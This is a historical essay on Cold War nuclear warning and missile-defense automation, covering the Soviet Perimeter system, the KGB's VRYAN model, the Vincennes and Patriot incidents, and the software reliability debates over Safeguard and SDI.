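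The best evidence on the other side comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In the copy at the National Archives, the Board estimates that 95 percent of Soviet silo-based missiles could launch within several minutes. Crews in exercises sometimes fired within three minutes of an order, and in most simulations without surprise the missiles launched before American warheads arrived. So the Soviet Union could probably have launched on warning if its crews were expecting the order. These findings don't show whether its leaders would have done so based on warnings from one set of satellites with a poor record.

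### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. The Board thought the whole arsenal would then probably "sit by, helpless". The Soviets developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to address this problem. Colonel Valery Yarynich was assigned to perfect the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as troubled and "partially automatic". It went on combat duty in 1985, two years after Petrov's alarm.

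Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, as quoted by Warrior Maven, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student history, together give this sequence:

1. Leaders who fear an attack give permission in advance.
2. Sensors detect signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shock, light and air pressure.
3. All communication with the leadership fails.
4. A few duty officers in a deep bunker can then launch command rockets.
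5. The rockets broadcast launch orders as they fly, and the surviving missiles leave their silos.

Requiring several conditions at once gives good protection only if they fail independently, and these might not. Leaders would give permission during a crisis, when a limited strike or a nuclear accident is also most likely, and one nuclear explosion could both shake the ground and cut the communication lines. The crew were the last safeguard, but they would have been badly placed to judge the situation. Petrov could telephone other people and wait to see whether anything landed, whereas the officers in the bunker would get the power to fire only after losing contact with anyone who could tell them what had happened.

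Witnesses and writers disagree about whether a version without the crew ever existed. According to an account printed by Daily Kos (2009), the Soviets planned a fully automated system called Dead Hand but dropped it because even they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. But Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, used the same name for one of two triggers on a system of command rockets that he described as real. Hoffman's summary of his own book, *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, says that the Soviets "invented" an automatic system to launch all their missiles if the leaders were wiped out, which could mean that they designed it or that they built it. Part of the disagreement may be about what the name referred to. Without the design papers, outsiders cannot tell whether full automation was a rejected proposal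 or a mode that engineers built and left switched off.

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired magazine passage in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, a second Russian source who knew the system, defend Perimeter as a way to prevent war by restraining Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was to cool down the "hotheads". A leader who sees an unconfirmed warning and expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to fire at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can turn Perimeter on and wait.

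This is a good argument for waiting, but it moves the risk to the bunker. According to the National Security Archive, Hoffman wrote that Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, was uneasy when he learned that the system gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation". The Daily Kos account adds that it was also dangerous for the Soviets to keep Perimeter secret. The Board's review supports the point about secrecy, because five years after Perimeter went on duty it reported no evidence that authority to launch had passed to military commanders.

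Perimeter's secrecy did not weaken its effect on Soviet leaders, who knew about the system, but it prevented the system from deterring an American planner who hoped to win by killing them. A little recent evidence bears on how much publicity might matter. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian nuclear threat over Estonia. Automating the threat made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe it. The politicians did not find it more believable on average, but they were nine points more willing to back down. However, the experiment tested a threat made to help an invasion, while Perimeter was for retaliation.

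### RYAN and the computer model

In 1981 Soviet intelligence went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The collection effort was called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. According to a CIA history of the episode (CIA, 1997), the fear behind it was closer to genuine than to propaganda.

The KGB already had a computer model, which the Board calls VRYAN, for the same problem. It went into use in 1979 and held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. These were reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new figures. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on that scale.

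| Soviet score | How the KGB reportedly read it |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; leaders would hear that nobody could guarantee the country's security |

One passage in the review, partly blacked out, mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40.

Because the scale fixed American power at 100, the score could fall even while the Soviet Union grew stronger. If Soviet power rose by 10 percent and American power by 50 percent, a score of 60 would drop to 44. The more important problem was that the KGB read a measure of strength as a warning of attack. This assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became clearly superior, and better data could not have corrected that assumption. In Ward Edwards's American scheme for judging the risk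 of war, people at least estimated how much more likely each report was if an attack was coming.

The Board thought the model may have appealed to the Politburo because nearly all its senior members had trained as engineers and would have taken a scientific-looking number seriously. The score reportedly reached them every month, so it probably increased their fear, though it could not show whether that fear was justified. The size of this effect is uncertain, as the Board itself said. The Board found no military plans tied to the score, and it cited American intelligence simulations, built to approximate the model, that suggested Soviet forces really were vulnerable. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Many of his senior specialists on the United States seriously doubted his views, but a group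 of technocrats persuaded him that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind.

In 1984, American analysts dismissed the scare as propaganda. Unredacted's *Nate Jones, Able Archer 83*, a catalogue of documents on the period, suggests that Soviet leaders were afraid and also exploited the fear. The Board mainly objected to the analysts' method. It wanted them to state, for each explanation, how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. VRYAN gave Soviet leaders a single score without these estimates.

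### Whether a better system would have been believed

The Politburo saw a number from a model that most of its members could not inspect, whereas Petrov knew his machine and its faults. Getto argues that Petrov was right to be skeptical because the system was new and untested, and that an officer facing dozens of confident alerts from a modern AI system might have done worse. Improving a warning system could therefore make its remaining errors more dangerous, because people would stop doubting it.

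A warning system with fewer false alarms can still lead to more mistaken confirmations if officers trust it more. Suppose a poor system gives one serious false alarm a year and officers wrongly confirm one in 100 of them, or one per century. Engineers then cut the false alarms to one every 20 years, but officers have come to trust the system and confirm half of them. This results in one mistaken confirmation every 40 years, because the share of false alarms that officers confirmed rose 50-fold, while the number of false alarms fell only 20-fold. If officers had confirmed one in ten instead, the better system would have been safer, with one mistaken confirmation every 200 years.

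Petrov's case can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Some of his reasons for doubting the warning would have applied even to a reliable system. Five missiles were a strange way to start a war however good the satellites were, though he could not have used that reason if the computer had reported hundreds, as NORAD's screens did in 1979. A better filter might also have removed the reflections, leaving no alarm to doubt. He still put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50, which was high given Oko's record.

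By his own account, Petrov rejected an alert that the computer had rated as highly reliable. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, though Getto also presents the incident as a case in which that bias nearly ended the world. The laboratory experiments on machine advice are better evidence for the bias because they compared people who had the advice with people who did not, while the Serpukhov incident involved only one officer and one alarm.

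Petrov's case establishes that a computer could give its highest rating to a false attack, and that an officer whose rules required him to follow it could still refuse. Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the warning on as real. He may have been right, but nobody tested them. An officer who had confirmed a false alarm that someone higher up then caught would have had little reason to tell a journalist.

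## Investigations of combat errors with Aegis and Patriot

Unlike Petrov and NORAD's duty officers, who could accept or reject a warning but controlled no weapons, the crews of Aegis ships and Patriot batteries controlled weapons and had minutes or seconds to decide. Aegis, for which RCA won the main contract in 1969, is the Navy's system of radars, computers and displays for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. Patriot is a mobile air defense missile system that Raytheon built and the Army began fielding in 1984. Both systems were used in the Persian Gulf region in conditions their designers had not planned for. Patriot's designers had expected it to be used against Soviet aircraft over Europe, and the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean.

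### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military's inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments.

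Analysts at a naval laboratory recovered the ship's computer tapes, which held the airliner's position, altitude and radio codes second by second. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway and sent only a civilian code. Captain Will Rogers fired because he believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and his crew had told him it was descending toward the ship.

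The first error was labeling the airliner an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and only military aircraft use the type called Mode II. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the airport and queried it with a separate device. The device did not follow the target automatically, so it kept listening near the runway for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the ship's large screens.

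People misidentified the airliner, although a badly designed device helped mislead the supervisor. The tapes do not support the claim in Kania (2018), *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, that Aegis made the error and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. The main Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

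The altitude error is harder to explain, because the correct figure was on the operators' own consoles.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

These recollections came from several people and may not all describe what the crew saw before firing. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles. Fogarty matched this to the airliner's real altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea.

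The reports that the airliner was descending came mainly from one petty officer, the tactical information coordinator. He started making them when it was about 15 miles away, repeated them over a crowded voice circuit, and was reportedly yelling by the end. Rogers's air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but passed the report on without checking. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show live altitudes. By Crowe's account, Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

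Others in the same room were using the correct altitudes. The ship's radio warnings to the airliner gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

### How the inquiry explained the altitude error

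Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. He drew on their conclusions to suggest "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they are already sure of. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, so he reported what an attacking F-14 would do.

Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for the altitude. Or the coordinator may have mixed up the two numbers on his screen. The inquiry could not determine which explanation was correct. Better selection and training might reduce scenario fulfillment, but confusion between two numbers is mostly a problem of display and procedure.

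Investigators could not tell from the tapes how much the false report mattered, because they could not recover what Rogers and his two senior assistants had called up on their consoles. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser. Crowe thought one piece of information was unlikely to have changed the decision, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

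Fogarty believed Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system. This is close to the opposite of automation bias. The adviser had trusted experienced colleagues over the machine, and he told investigators he "had no reason to doubt them".

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, but Crowe asked for design changes. He wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he wanted a way to separate vital information from the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised to modify the displays and to test Aegis operators psychologically.

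More than a decade earlier, an engineer named Matt Jaffe had asked for almost the same indicator, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. Jaffe had used earlier systems at sea in the Vietnam War and worked for RCA in the mid-1970s. He argued for a display of how fast an altitude was changing, to the point of screaming at his boss, but lost the argument. Without it, operators had to remember or write down one altitude and compare it with the next. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

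*Machine Failing* also describes Captain Kristen Dotterway's theory about track numbers. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner 4474. The Sides had labeled it 4131, and Aegis apparently merged the two tracks under that number without alerting the operators. The number 4474 then went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have received data on that aircraft's descent instead of data on the airliner.

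Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared a number on the data link. But in his own timeline, an operator called up the old number, 4474, about two minutes before the launch and got an aircraft 110 miles away. So the old number did lead to a different aircraft, as Dotterway's theory requires. That aircraft was at 11,900 feet, though, and the timeline doesn't show that the coordinator looked at it.

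The criticism of the display explains why the mistake was easy to make and hard for others to notice, but a better display might not have prevented it, because the adviser never looked at the altitude he already had.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the computer handled time.

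When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it; otherwise, the system filters it out.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds in a 24-bit register. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal:

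$$0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100\ldots_2$$

Cutting this off after 23 binary places, which would leave one bit of the register for the sign, loses 0.8/2²³ of a second, or about 0.0000000954 seconds, at every tick. After 100 hours the clock has ticked 3.6 million times, so the error is

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

This agrees with GAO's figures.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
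|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far. The shifts in the table imply a target moving at 2,000 meters per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the final shift would be about 575 meters, still four times the shift at which the system lost its target.

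The prediction depends on the short interval since the last detection, so nearly all of the error would have canceled out if the computer had converted the times at both ends of that interval in the same way. GAO's report gives the size of the drift but does not explain why the error did not cancel.

The Army had two weeks' warning from Israeli data, received on February 11, that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials could have used the data to predict a 50 percent shift after 20 hours, but they did not do the calculation, because they assumed that other crews never ran their systems for so long. Patriot's designers had expected batteries to move every few hours to avoid detection, but in the Gulf the batteries stayed in one place to guard airfields and cities.

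Programmers had corrected the software by February 16. On February 21 the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because the Army needed ten days to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

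The crew could not have overridden this error, because the system never confirmed a target for them to accept or reject. They could have restarted the computer every few hours if someone had told them to. GAO did not try to determine whether a Patriot with an accurate clock would have destroyed the Scud. The Army did not run an endurance test to look for other problems with long operation until after the war. Critics of missile defense had already argued that some software faults would show up only in real use.

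### Patriot's automatic mode in 2003

Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in the Iraq War of 2003. The shoot-downs bear on Cold War design because the logic of Patriot's automatic mode predated Patriot. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him this logic came from Safeguard, the missile defense system that the Army briefly operated in the 1970s.

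Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley thought the automatic mode had suited Safeguard, which would have intercepted nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in crowded airspace at lower altitudes, where many objects are hard to classify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

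When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Scuds were too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley writes that the Army was overconfident after the war, even though Patriot's worst failure in it had been a software error. The Army then cut training and put less experienced people on the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

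On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed batteries to fire at such missiles in self-defense. According to a British inquiry that *Machine Failing* quotes, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar's battery without causing casualties.

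After the Tornado incident, commanders ordered launchers kept on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing several batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot. The human check that commanders had added depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, which mode his batteries were in.

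The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to three shortfalls. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars. The Army had also given a largely automatic system to operators it had "trained to trust the system's software", an approach suited to heavy missile attacks.

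Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the month of war in which the nine missile engagements took place. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate chosen for illustration, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who ordered the launchers made ready, on the ground that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defense branch, asked in 2004 for a study of the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley joined that work. When he shared his 1992 paper, an Army investigator told him it had "predicted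 everything that happened to Patriot".

Hawley has an interest in this version of events because it proves him right. The Defense Science Board independently supported his account of the training but put more weight on identification equipment and communications. It also said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, so nobody can reliably say how much misplaced trust was to blame.

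After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given, so the rule effectively made Patriot unusable for the rest of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Comparing the three errors

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Dhahran, 1991 | Iraq, 2003 |
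|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the computer | Correct altitude | Clock a third of a second off | Aircraft or interference classified as a missile |
| What the crew did | Reported a descent and fired | Had no confirmed target | Followed or failed to stop the system |
| Time to decide | Less than four minutes | None | About one minute for the Tornado |
| What might have helped | Reading the altitude on the console | Restarting the computer | Checking the classification against other evidence |

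No single rule about trusting computers would have prevented all three errors. Teaching crews to rely more on the display might have saved Flight 655, but the Army trained Patriot crews in roughly that way before the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003. More skepticism would not have helped at Dhahran, because the crew had nothing on the display to doubt.

*Machine Failing* finds a common cause in military purchasing, where contractors hear from operators too late to change a design. In all three cases, somebody had noticed a relevant weakness beforehand. Jaffe had asked for a better display, the Israelis had measured the clock error, and Hawley and the training exercises had exposed problems with Patriot. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because large weapons programs generate many warnings and investigators look for the ones that came true.

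### What inquiries by the services can establish

The Vincennes inquiry is most believable where its findings embarrassed the Navy. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's evidence contradicted him on all three points. Crowe probably repeated the crew's mistakes in good faith, because the ship's report that day described the aircraft as descending and gave its speed as 445 knots (512 miles per hour).

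The inquiry's judgments about blame are weaker evidence. Crowe reviewed an investigation of an event he had already explained on television. He gave Iran the principal responsibility and wrote that Rogers had no other prudent course, although the captain of the Sides had looked at the same aircraft and reached a different conclusion. But the Sides was not in the aircraft's path, so its captain could more safely wait. In an interview in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), John Buche, a State Department official, remembered the government being in "full damage-control mode". The Vincennes's radio warnings placed the ship in international waters, but *Machine Failing* places it in Iran's.

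An inquiry can also describe the last few minutes before an error accurately but omit the years that led up to them. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis until leaked findings blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page report and none to RCA. It argues that the operators who staff such boards avoid implicating senior purchasing officials. But Fogarty and Crowe were willing to question the design, since they recommended changes to the displays.

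GAO was in a stronger position to investigate the Patriot failure at Dhahran because it worked for Congress, examined the Patriot program's instructions itself and did not submit a draft to the Pentagon for comment. The Defense Science Board's task force was less independent. Several members worked for defense companies or laboratories, and the military and contractors, including Raytheon, gave most of its briefings. The task force's full report is classified.

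In 1991 American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use the recorders, and measurements from their batteries exposed the clock error.

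## Arguments that missile-defense software could not be trusted

Beginning in 1969, computer specialists warned that the software for a defense against nuclear missiles would contain hidden faults, and that its first realistic test would be a nuclear attack. Nobody had fought such a battle, so they argued from what programmers can know in advance. The Patriot battery at Dhahran later failed after running much longer than its designers had planned.

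### The Safeguard debate

Safeguard began in March 1969, when the Nixon administration redirected an earlier project called Sentinel. According to *Safeguard System*, a chapter of the official project history, the first plan allowed for up to 12 sites. Many of the scientists who spoke against it were physicists, and their arguments were mostly about weapons. *York Testifies on ABM* (1969), in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reports the congressional testimony of Herbert York, a physicist and former head of Pentagon research. York said an attacker could exhaust or destroy the defense with small, inaccurate warheads and save the large, accurate ones for the missile silos. Anyone could follow this argument by counting, since a site with 100 interceptors cannot stop a 101st warhead even if every interceptor works.

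J. C. R. Licklider, by then back at MIT, made a different argument in "Underestimates and Overexpectations", his chapter in a critical book on the antiballistic missile (ABM) that Abram Chayes and Jerome Wiesner edited that year. He argued that planners repeatedly underestimated the cost and difficulty of large computer systems and expected too much of them. In his view, big programs became dependable when people used them for the real job and fixed the errors they found, which nobody could do with a missile defense. Daniel McCracken, an author of popular programming textbooks, led a group called Computer Professionals Against the ABM, which also doubted that the computers would work when needed.

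York raised a related problem in a *Scientific American* article that summer. He pointed out that a missile defense needs a hair trigger, so that it never misses a surprise attack, and a stiff trigger, so that it never fires by mistake. Changing the firing threshold reduces one risk only by increasing the other.

Officials sometimes claimed more expert support than they had. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter on the advisers in this debate, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, as saying that a committee's report had found Safeguard's equipment able to do the job. Committee member Sidney Drell replied that Foster was crediting the committee with recommendations it had not made.

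### How Bell Laboratories tested Safeguard

Bell Laboratories, which designed Safeguard for the Army, believed it had proved the doubters wrong. According to *Management and Overall Approach*, the part of its history that draws lessons from the project, development stayed on schedule and the system met its performance specifications. One software contract covered up to about 800 people and had reached more than $130 million by October 1974.

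The engineers spent most of the development time and money on testing. They ran field experiments at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and tried the software on a partial copy of the system in New Jersey. They also planned to equip every site to simulate a full-scale attack, because the system might never be used in battle before the one it was built for.

Testers at Bell Laboratories could always think of more software tests than they had time to run. So they listed the system's main capabilities and decided, for each test, whether to leave each capability out, try it under normal conditions or put it under stress. With 20 capabilities, for example, there would be $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, and running one a minute would take more than 6,600 years. Bell Laboratories thought the tests it chose were adequate. In one case it changed the real system to suit the test, accepting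 slightly lower performance because the simulator could not otherwise handle the heaviest traffic.

The same history also supports the critics by showing that the engineers worked from incomplete requirements. They had major problems with the long-range radar's software, mostly because they had no complete and consistent set of requirements that they could check on a prototype. From 1967 to 1972 they also asked repeatedly for measurements of how Soviet missiles looked on radar at Safeguard's frequencies. Data remained scarce at one frequency, and nobody ever collected any at the other. The programs that decided which objects to shoot at needed this information, so the specification that the engineers met left out important facts about Soviet missiles.

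Nobody can say how well the finished system would have worked in an attack. The North Dakota site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

The Safeguard missile-defense system gave its operators little room to override it. The Army wanted controls for holding fire and for forcing an interception because crews used such controls against aircraft. Bell Laboratories included them but considered them ineffective against missiles.

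### Why the physicists were heard first

Slayton attributes the physicists' early advantage to what she calls disciplinary repertoires, the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts use to frame a new problem. Physicists could calculate a radar's range and show their working, while programmers in 1969 could describe many late and faulty systems but had no accepted way to use them to predict how the next one would turn out.

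The Eastport Study Group later described the same handicap, although it was much more optimistic about missile defense. The group consisted of computing experts advising the managers of SDI, the Reagan administration's missile-defense program. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) said that no law or formula could accurately predict whether a large software project would succeed. The group expected software experts to lose arguments to people who could put a dollar figure on hardware savings.

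The Defense Department's first studies of SDI identified software as the main computing problem, as Cimbala (2014) notes in a review of Slayton's book. In June 1985 *The Atlantic* published an article on the subject by Jon Jacky. He writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a web page collecting his writings, that he believes it was the first in a popular publication. But Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, another review of Slayton, writes that the argument that the software could not be trusted began to register with the Reagan administration only when a senior software engineer resigned from the program in 1985.

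That suggests a new body of knowledge was not enough to get attention until an insider gave up his position. Webber also faults Slayton for leaving out funding and lobbying, a fair objection since contractors and laboratories had an interest in treating software as one more problem for paid research to solve.

### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, an engineer and professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned in June 1985 from SDI's panel on computing for battle management. He had developed influential methods for dividing large programs into manageable parts and had worked for years with the Navy on the flight software of an attack aircraft. SDI's managers had appointed him to the panel at $1,000 a day. He enclosed eight short essays with his resignation letter and published them that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

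Parnas had concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the missile-defense software. He reasoned that the United States would therefore have to keep its nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union, which could not be sure the defense would fail, would build more of its own. He had no general objection to military work, but he thought it would be unprofessional to keep taking money for a job he believed impossible.

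He began with how software differs from most other things engineers build. A bridge that holds ten tons and twenty tons will also hold fifteen, because its behavior changes smoothly with the load. Engineers can test a few points and use mathematics to fill in the rest. A program jumps between separate states, and changing a single bit can send it down a different path. A memory of 300 bits has $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Software also has much less repetition than computer chips, which have many states but repeat the same small circuits, which engineers can test thoroughly.

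Programmers would also have to write missile-defense software from a specification of an attack that nobody had seen, and if the specification was wrong, the program would be wrong even if they followed it perfectly. The program would have to tell warheads from decoys that the Soviet Union had designed to fool it and kept secret. The Soviet Union could change the decoys after the program was finished. It could also destroy some of the sensors and computers during the battle, so the programmers could not know which parts of the system would still be working.

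People usually discover software errors by using a system. Parnas argued that no test could reproduce a large nuclear attack, and that a real one would be over before anyone could correct the program. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, shows how easily ordinary tests can miss a fault. Before the first space shuttle launch, a correction to an earlier timing error left a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would be out of step when turned on. Even if engineers had started the system 46 times, they would have had only an even chance of seeing the fault. It appeared shortly before liftoff, and NASA postponed the flight, but a missile defense could not postpone an attack.

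Parnas also argued against the proposed solutions. Better programming methods, including his own, would reduce errors but not make the software trustworthy. Expert systems take their rules from human specialists, and nobody was a specialist in this kind of battle. In "automatic programming", a computer would write the program from a description of the task, but someone would still have to supply that description. A mathematical proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, so it needs the same description. In 1985 people could prove only fairly small programs correct, and Parnas doubted that they could describe mathematically what should happen when half the computers had failed.

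The conclusion is that a missile defense might have worked on the first attempt, but nobody could have known that beforehand. This is a strong reason against replacing nuclear deterrence with such a defense, but a much weaker reason to think the defense would have had no effect. Other computer scientists went further. The *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, a petition that an assistant professor circulated among colleagues, says that a defense reliable enough to protect the American population from a Soviet first strike was not technically feasible.

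### The Eastport panel's answer

The rest of the panel continued as the Eastport Study Group and thanked Parnas in its report. The group accepted most of his premises. It wrote that the software would contain errors and that only a war could test the whole system. It did not expect AI, program proofs or automatic programming to be enough, and it foresaw no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines of error-free code.

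The Eastport Study Group disagreed with David Parnas about what a good design could do. Contractors had designed their systems around sensors and weapons, expecting to add battle management later for less than 5 percent of the total cost. The group wanted to start with the software and choose whatever arrangement kept it simple, even if that wasted some weapons. Orbiting stations would form small battle groups that could track and shoot mostly on their own. In a preliminary simulation, stations that chose their own targets needed only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defense.

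If that figure is right, the simpler software is well worth the tradeoff. But the figure depends on how well each station can detect what is happening around it. If 100 stations each fired once at one of 100 missiles at random, about 37 missiles would escape while others were hit several times.

Loose coordination was attractive mainly because it made testing easier. The panel compared testing such a defense with testing nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, and one missile's failure does not cause another's, planners can expect about 800 hits from 1,000 missiles. If the true success rate is exactly 80 percent, the number of hits would seldom fall outside 775 to 825. Similarly, engineers could test one battle group and infer how the whole defense would perform.

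This argument directly answers Parnas's premise about testing, but it works only if the groups fail independently. Borning objected that each station would still have to do nearly everything the whole system did, so its software would be about as complex. Stations would also affect one another, for example when debris from one station's target confused another's sensors. He also described how a single unusual hardware fault brought down the entire ARPANET, a military-funded computer network, in October 1980. The network's designers had intended to make such a failure impossible, and the weakness had stayed hidden through several years of daily use.

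The Eastport Study Group also proposed guarding against shared faults by having different companies write different software for the same job. It advised SDI's managers to find out whether separate teams would make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on this question, in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that decided whether to launch an interceptor. Most versions rarely or never failed in a million test cases, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different teams probably find the same parts of a problem difficult. Using different versions still helps, but engineers cannot calculate the chance that they all fail together by multiplying their failure rates.

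The panel had weaker answers to the problem of mistaken specifications. If everyone misunderstands what a Soviet decoy looks like, independent stations will all shoot at the wrong objects. The panel recommended simulation, "red teams" to invent attacks, and a design that would let programmers add new parts quickly. These measures would help only against surprises that somebody had thought of before the war.

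Its members also insisted that people would keep control, and suggested that commanders could authorize only some of the battle groups, to match the size of the attack. Borning pointed out that the defense would have to start shooting within about 90 seconds of a launch, leaving national leaders almost no chance to decide anything. At most, they could decide in advance when to switch the system on.

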